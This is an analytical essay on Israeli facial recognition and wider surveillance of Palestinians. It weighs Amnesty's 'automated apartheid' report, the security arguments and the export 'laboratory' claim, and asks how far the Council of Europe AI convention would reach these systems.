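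Israel rejects the accusation of apartheid. Its Foreign Ministry called the allegations in Amnesty's 2022 report false and said the report denied Israel's right to exist as the nation state of the Jewish people. Yair Lapid, then foreign minister, said Israel was a democracy committed to international law and open to scrutiny. Israel has also long argued that the West Bank is "disputed" rather than occupied, and that its human rights treaty obligations do not apply there. Amnesty says the International Court of Justice and the UN bodies that monitor those treaties have rejected the treaty argument.

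In July 2024 the International Court of Justice found in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states, that Israel's laws and measures maintain a near-complete separation between settlers and Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. It held that this breached Article 3 of the international convention against racial discrimination, in which states condemn "racial segregation and apartheid" and undertake to eradicate both. The court did not say whether it had found segregation or apartheid, and judges who wrote separately disagreed about this. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the opinion, saying that the Jewish people are not occupiers in their own land.

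The opinion considerably strengthens Amnesty's starting point, since the court examined residence permits, restrictions on movement and demolitions and found systematic separation. But the court left open whether "apartheid" is the right legal term.

### How much is automated?

Amnesty International's news release *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians* says that Red Wolf uses its data to determine whether someone can pass. But according to the soldiers' testimony, a soldier still reads the screen, matches faces to identity cards and releases the turnstile. Mahmoudi gave Democracy Now! much the same account.

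A video that Amnesty released with the report goes further than the evidence. Mahmoudi asks viewers to imagine a villager visiting a sick relative in Hebron. A yellow light comes on, the camera enrols him, and from then on every checkpoint in the occupied territories and Israel can identify him. Amnesty had studied checkpoints only in Hebron and East Jerusalem. The soldier who told Breaking the Silence about Red Wolf dismissed the yellow signal as "a computer bug".

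The word "automated" in the report's title is a fair description of how the system recognises faces and collects new ones, but a poor one of the decision to let someone through. Most of what Amnesty objects to in Hebron, including the closed streets and the separate roads for settlers, needs no software. Mahmoudi's phrase, that facial recognition is "augmenting, reinforcing, entrenching" aspects of apartheid, is more accurate than the title.

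The technology may still greatly affect how thoroughly a state can enforce such rules. In remarks shown on Democracy Now! about the comparison with South Africa, Cambridge professor Saul Dubow said that the apartheid government had hoped to gather all useful information about Black people in one central bureau. It never managed this with paper records. Dubow argued that digital technology gives Israel far more control, but he also stressed that the two cases differ in important ways.

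### Shtaya and the report

Amnesty cites "Nowhere to hide" in four footnotes, three of which give the author's surname as "Mona". The footnotes cover the purpose of Wolf Pack, the 2015 camera budget in Jerusalem, the municipality's count of 1,000 cameras, and the ability of the city's cameras to detect objects and unusual events. These are background facts, many of which Shtaya had taken from other sources. The count of 1,000 cameras comes from a 2020 Haaretz report, so its appearance in both Shtaya and Amnesty is not independent confirmation.

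Amnesty also thanks 7amleh, where Shtaya worked, among the people and organisations that advised or helped it. It does not thank her by name, and nothing in the report shows that she helped to design the research. Both works also use the image of the panopticon. Amnesty describes a "double panopticon" in Silwan, with police cameras pointing outward from the centre and settlers' cameras pointing inward from the edge. It does not cite Shtaya for this, and the comparison is so common in writing about surveillance that Amnesty had little need to take it from her.

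Shtaya's article appeared in April 2022, a year before Amnesty made Red Wolf public, so she could not have discussed what the system does at a checkpoint. She also covered a broader subject, including phone networks, social media companies and the Palestinian Authority, none of which Amnesty examined in this report. Amnesty mostly adds to her argument the accounts of people like Neda and Sara, who describe in detail how they behave when they think a camera is on them. Shtaya had asserted that Palestinians behave this way but had offered little direct testimony.

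After the report came out, Shtaya discussed it with Mahmoudi and the Palestinian writer Jalal Abukhater on The New Arab Voice, a podcast written by Nick McAlpin. By then she had left 7amleh.

Shtaya later adopted Amnesty's phrase "automated apartheid" and stretched it to cover almost any technology with which Israel controls Palestinians. In September 2024, in Mondoweiss' *Israel is joining the first global AI convention, here's why that's dangerous*, she objected to Israel's signing a treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights that it had helped to draft. She wrote that Israel had been "systematically automating its apartheid system", and her examples included Blue Wolf and Red Wolf, a "smart shooter" in Hebron, and Israel's control of Palestinian internet access. She placed these alongside Lavender and Habsora, systems that the Israeli army has used to choose targets in Gaza. Amnesty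 had used the phrase for facial recognition in two cities, and its fieldwork supports only a small part of Shtaya's broader use.

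## Disputes over security, the export trade and regulation

### Security or control

The Israeli army has said very little in public about why it uses Blue Wolf. Levy (2021), in *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank*, quoted a short statement that the army issued after the Washington Post's investigation. The army described the system as part of the war on terror and of efforts to improve the quality of life of Palestinians in the West Bank, but it named no attack that Blue Wolf had stopped.

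Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation wall, has made the security case in more detail. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend interviewed him in February 2022 and quotes him at length in *Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023). During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army suspected almost every unmarried man between 17 and 25, especially those from refugee camps. Soldiers strip-searched such men at checkpoints and detained them without warrants. Later, people who did not fit the profile carried out "lone wolf" attacks. Tirza said biometrics allowed the army "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he founded a biometric surveillance firm and markets body cameras with facial recognition to police forces abroad. When Goodfriend pressed him for specific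 benefits to Israel, he answered in general terms.

Facial recognition does not obviously solve the problem Tirza describes. It identifies people, so a lone attacker with a clean record would come up green. It is better suited to finding people the army already wants without searching every young man in the queue. But the soldier who described Red Wolf never saw a red signal and thought wanted people were taking other routes. If he was right, the cameras may have protected the settlers near his checkpoint without leading to any arrests.

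Shai Cohen, a 23-year-old settler, told Labadie that Hebron's cameras do a great deal to help settlers feel safe. Neither he nor the army offered figures on whether attacks in the city had fallen. Goodfriend points out that biometric surveillance did not prevent a series of attacks inside Israel in the spring of 2022. Palestinian attackers killed 29 Israelis that year, and Israeli forces killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. These numbers don't show whether surveillance reduces attacks, because there might have been more without it.

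The claim about shorter waits has better support. According to Goodfriend, soldiers used to wait 20 to 30 minutes for someone's record, and Blue Wolf made it available immediately. But a soldier can get the same record by scanning an identity card, so most of the time saved comes from having the database on a phone. Facial recognition helps mainly when someone has no card, or at a turnstile where the person is already in the system.

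Israeli officials have also promised a "frictionless" occupation, in which technology reduces contact between soldiers and Palestinians. Building the database increased that contact. "We don't need suspicious signs in order to take photos," a veteran who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence. Another testimony describes an assertive squad commander photographing people who had said they were unwilling. This friction might ease once the army has most people's faces on file.

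Other contact between soldiers and residents would continue. In early 2021 the army put cameras on the roof of a Hebron woman whom Goodfriend calls Samira, a mother of six. The only way up is through her front door and living room. Soldiers had occasionally entered the house before, but now they came without warning whenever the cameras needed rebooting or repair. Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinges. Samira keeps her hijab on when she is alone in case a soldier walks in, whereas the women in Jerusalem who stayed covered at home were afraid of being seen by a camera.

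Soldiers cut down an oak tree that had screened the patio of her neighbour Amahl, and put up a post with a camera facing Amahl's front door. Amahl's son hung a tarpaulin in front of the camera, but the army took it down the next day. Amahl had heard rumours about what the cameras could do, and felt watched even in her bedroom with the curtains closed. Her account fits Shtaya's panopticon argument, since rumours alone affected her behaviour, whether or not the cameras could see inside.

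Goodfriend spent 24 months on fieldwork in Israel and the West Bank, but the article quotes only a few residents of Hebron, and the activist Issa Amro introduced her to Samira. The article shows how cameras can bring more soldiers into a home, but not how often this happens. Amro co-founded Youth Against Settlements and helped Breaking the Silence and the Washington Post expose Blue Wolf. He is also the guide whom a soldier scanned and arrested in June 2022, according to Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism*. Quite a lot of the published testimony from Hebron therefore comes from Amro or people he knows, and the soldiers' accounts are valuable partly because they come from other sources.

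Amro (2026) makes a stronger claim than Shtaya. In *Israeli border tech is not about security*, he calls the technology "a tool for ethnic cleansing" and says it is designed to drive Palestinians out of central Hebron and make way for settlements. He describes a drone that stops every few minutes about 15 metres from his house to film him in his yard. The army evicted his family from another house, where he had lived as a child, and closed the area while a settlement grew there.

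The eviction is good evidence that Palestinians are losing parts of Hebron, but soldiers carried it out, and it does not show what the cameras are for. Goodfriend also thinks surveillance contributes to dispossession. Samira and Amahl both said it was unbearable to go on living that way, but neither suggested that Blue Wolf would make her leave. Supporting Amro's claim would require either army documents explaining why the cameras went where they did, or figures showing that families leave heavily watched streets faster than similar streets nearby.

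Sources inside Israeli intelligence provide better evidence that surveillance has purposes beyond preventing attacks. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, and training it on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already described it in a little-noticed public lecture in 2024. A source said that even a phone call telling someone to come outside was "gold", because the model needed examples of spoken Arabic, which is scarce online.

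An intelligence source who had followed the army's work on language models said, "This is not just about preventing shooting attacks." With so much data, the source could also track human rights activists or monitor Palestinian building in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. Unit 8200 already used smaller models to find people who expressed a desire to attack soldiers or settlers, or merely anger at the occupation. Looking for potential attackers is ordinary security work, but those angry at the occupation must include a large part of the population. Several sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to put someone in administrative detention, a renewable six-month imprisonment without charge or trial. One said that a division commander sometimes just wanted 100 arrests a month in his area.

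These language models could provide a reason to suspect someone with no record, which facial recognition does not. This makes them potentially more useful against lone attackers and more dangerous for anyone who complains about the army on the phone. The army told the reporters only that professionals follow a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible. The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not confirm whether the army had deployed it. They did not connect it to Blue Wolf or to the cameras in Hebron.

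The sources' accounts make it hard to believe that security is the only purpose of the wider surveillance effort, but they do not show that security is a pretext. To judge how much security facial recognition provides, outsiders would need to know how many arrests began with a face match, what the people arrested had done, and how often the match was wrong. Amro told Goodfriend that Blue Wolf had flagged a 13-year-old girl on her way home from school and that soldiers held her for five hours. Outsiders cannot tell whether such errors are rare without the army's records.

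### The testing ground

In "Nowhere to hide", Shtaya called occupied Palestine an "open-air laboratory" where Israel tries out surveillance techniques before selling them to repressive governments. She had made the same argument to Al-Shabaka a few months earlier and repeated it in 2024. The claim is true of a particular product only if it was tried on Palestinians before it was sold abroad.

Her evidence of sales is strongest for spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone and access its messages, photos and calls. Newer versions can do this without the owner clicking on anything. Shtaya told Al-Shabaka that Morocco had used NSO's technology against political opponents, lawyers and human rights defenders. Investigators found Pegasus on the phone of Alaa al-Siddiq, a human rights defender from the United Arab Emirates who lived in Britain, after her death.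 Researchers at Citizen Lab and Amnesty also found it on the phones of staff at Palestinian human rights organisations.

So the same product was used against Palestinians and against dissidents elsewhere, though it is less clear which came first. Shtaya dates the surveillance of two of the Palestinian staff to 2020 and says Morocco had been using such tools in "previous years". Her examples are compatible with NSO selling Pegasus abroad first.

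For facial recognition there is more evidence of testing and less of sales. At a weapons exhibition in Tel Aviv in March 2022, Goodfriend found that the exhibitors included Oosto, which had equipped major West Bank checkpoints with cameras. Corsight AI, Tirza's business partner, was advertising "smart-policing solutions" to police forces worldwide. This shows that companies with ties to the occupation wanted foreign customers, but not that anyone bought their products or that the software was trained on Palestinian faces. Red Wolf's developer is still unknown, so nobody can trace that system to a product on sale elsewhere.

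Some of the clearest examples involve a remote-controlled weapon and border surveillance towers rather than spyware or facial recognition. In late 2022 the army confirmed that it was testing a remote-controlled system from the private firm Smart Shooter that fires rounds the army describes as non-lethal. Shtaya cites its use in Hebron. The lawyer Petra Molnar writes, in an article excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), that the surveillance towers on the southern US border come from Elbit Systems, an Israeli company that routinely tests its technology in the West Bank.

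Shir Hever, who writes on the economics of the occupation, objects to the laboratory comparison from a pro-Palestinian position. In Mondoweiss' *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli Apartheid* (2023), he argued that the Israeli arms industry presents the occupation as a laboratory because a reputation for tested weapons helps sell them. Activists who repeat the claim may therefore be advertising the products they want to stop. Hever thought the reputation was undeserved. He wrote that Legion-X, a drone swarm that Elbit promotes as AI-driven, has fewer AI features than a self-driving car. He also argued that Israel's spyware trade does not reflect a technical lead, because American and Russian intelligence agencies have spyware too but don't sell it, while the Israeli government authorised companies to sell theirs.

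Hever is right that an army's boasts are poor evidence of what its technology can do, and he criticised an earlier article by Goodfriend for relying on them. But Shtaya's claim does not require the technology to work well. A company can profit from having tried a mediocre product on Palestinians if the buyer is impressed, and the Palestinians have lost their privacy either way. Goodfriend's Hebron study, published a month after Hever's article, shows how to describe the systems without relying on such boasts. It discusses a similar warning by the scholar Rhys Machold, treats Tirza's promises as sales talk, and uses residents' testimony to describe what the systems do to people. Goodfriend also doubts that profit explains much, because the occupation may enrich a small class of entrepreneurs but any economic benefit to Israeli society as a whole is "tenuous at best".

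Hever also saw no reason to think Israel had any AI beyond what was commercially available. The Unit 8200 language model complicates this claim. The army built it because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, though it relied on reservists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Israel's advantage was the recordings, which others lacked. This supports a narrower version of the laboratory argument, in which control over Palestinians gives developers data they could not lawfully collect from most other people. The companies have not published the contracts, export licences and training records that would show whether any exported product has benefited from such data.

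### Boycotts and bans

Shtaya ended "Nowhere to hide" by urging people to press their governments to cut ties with manufacturers and suppliers of surveillance technology "until they comply with international law". Amnesty International, through its Ban the Scan campaign, wants a full ban on facial recognition for identification.

Such a ban would apply to any government, whether or not it has ties to Israel. In the West Bank it would stop one-to-many searches by Red Wolf and Blue Wolf, but a soldier could still type in an identity number and read someone's file in Wolf Pack. Spyware, phone interception, ordinary cameras and the soldiers on Samira's roof would also remain.

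Shtaya's proposal covers all these technologies, but it pressures the companies only until they comply. She does not explain what compliance would involve. It could mean refusing to supply settlements, or refusing to supply the Israeli army at all. Her proposal is compatible with a ban, and she noted with evident approval that at least a dozen American cities had banned government use of facial recognition. She had also asked Al-Shabaka's listeners to press for laws to stop their own security forces from using surveillance technology.

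Recent experience suggests that refusals by individual suppliers achieve little. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI rejected Unit 8200's request for direct access to the model behind ChatGPT. The unit then built its own model, and the army later used an OpenAI model bought through Microsoft's cloud service. Global Voices reports that hundreds of Google and Amazon employees condemned Project Nimbus, a billion-dollar contract that the two companies signed with the Israeli government in 2021. A boycott by governments would be harder to evade, especially if it also covered resellers. It would reduce Israeli exporters' sales, but it could not remove cameras already installed.

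A ban would be more thorough where it applied, but Israel would have to adopt it or other states enforce it, for instance by blocking exports of the software. The main drawback for Palestinians would be slower passage for those whom the turnstile now recognises. A soldier could still look up a card on a phone, so the ban need not bring back the half-hour waits.

### The AI convention

In September 2024 Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel is not a member of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, but it had taken part in the negotiations.

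Shtaya based her objection in Mondoweiss mainly on the war in Gaza and the army's use of Lavender and Habsora there. She thought the treaty gave Israel undeserved respectability, and she called on other countries to hold Israel to account.

The reasons Israeli officials gave for signing the treaty had nothing to do with the West Bank. All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty* quoted Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, who said the signing showed Israel's commitment to human rights and made it a full partner in shaping international policy. Gilad Noam, a deputy attorney general, said Israel wanted to show its allies that it shared their wish to foster innovation while protecting human rights. A supporter of Israel's participation could add that only states inside a treaty have obligations to the other parties, including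 reporting on their conduct.

The treaty would require little of the Israeli army, however. Article 3, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius as part of the convention, excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. It also exempts states from applying the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. Lavender and Habsora are military systems, so the convention does not cover them. Israel could argue that it also does not cover Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf, which its army runs and describes as part of a war on terror.

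Mabat 2000 is a harder case because the police run it. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), ordinary law enforcement is covered as long as national security is not at stake. The convention would probably apply when police use the cameras to catch a pickpocket in the Old City, but Israel would probably say that watching a demonstration at Damascus Gate is a national security matter and therefore exempt.

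Civil society groups opposed the national security exemption before the text was final. ECNL (2023), a European organisation that works on civil society law, argued that it was unjustified because human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights for national security if the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong, since states must still obey other international law. But they would not have to meet the convention's new requirements, to carry out risk assessments and offer remedies, for exempt systems.

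The exemptions weaken part of Shtaya's objection. Her article does not mention them and presents Israel's military systems as a contradiction of the treaty, which does not cover those systems. There is also no evidence that Israel wrote the exemptions for its own benefit; the wording on defence comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute. But the exemptions strengthen her broader complaint, because Israel could present its signature as proof of its commitment to human rights without changing any of the army systems she objects to. The preamble condemns "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but Article 16 leaves each state to decide whether any use of AI should be banned.

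So far the signature has had even less effect, because the convention is not in force. All Israel News reported that 57 nations had signed it, but that is evidently the number that negotiated it, made up of the Council of Europe's 46 members and 11 other states, including Israel. Only nine states and the European Union signed on the first day. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

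If Israel ratifies the convention, it may specify which territory is covered, and it is more likely to include East Jerusalem, which it has annexed, than the West Bank. Mabat 2000 is therefore the system the convention is most likely to cover, if Israel accepts that at least some police work in East Jerusalem is ordinary law enforcement.
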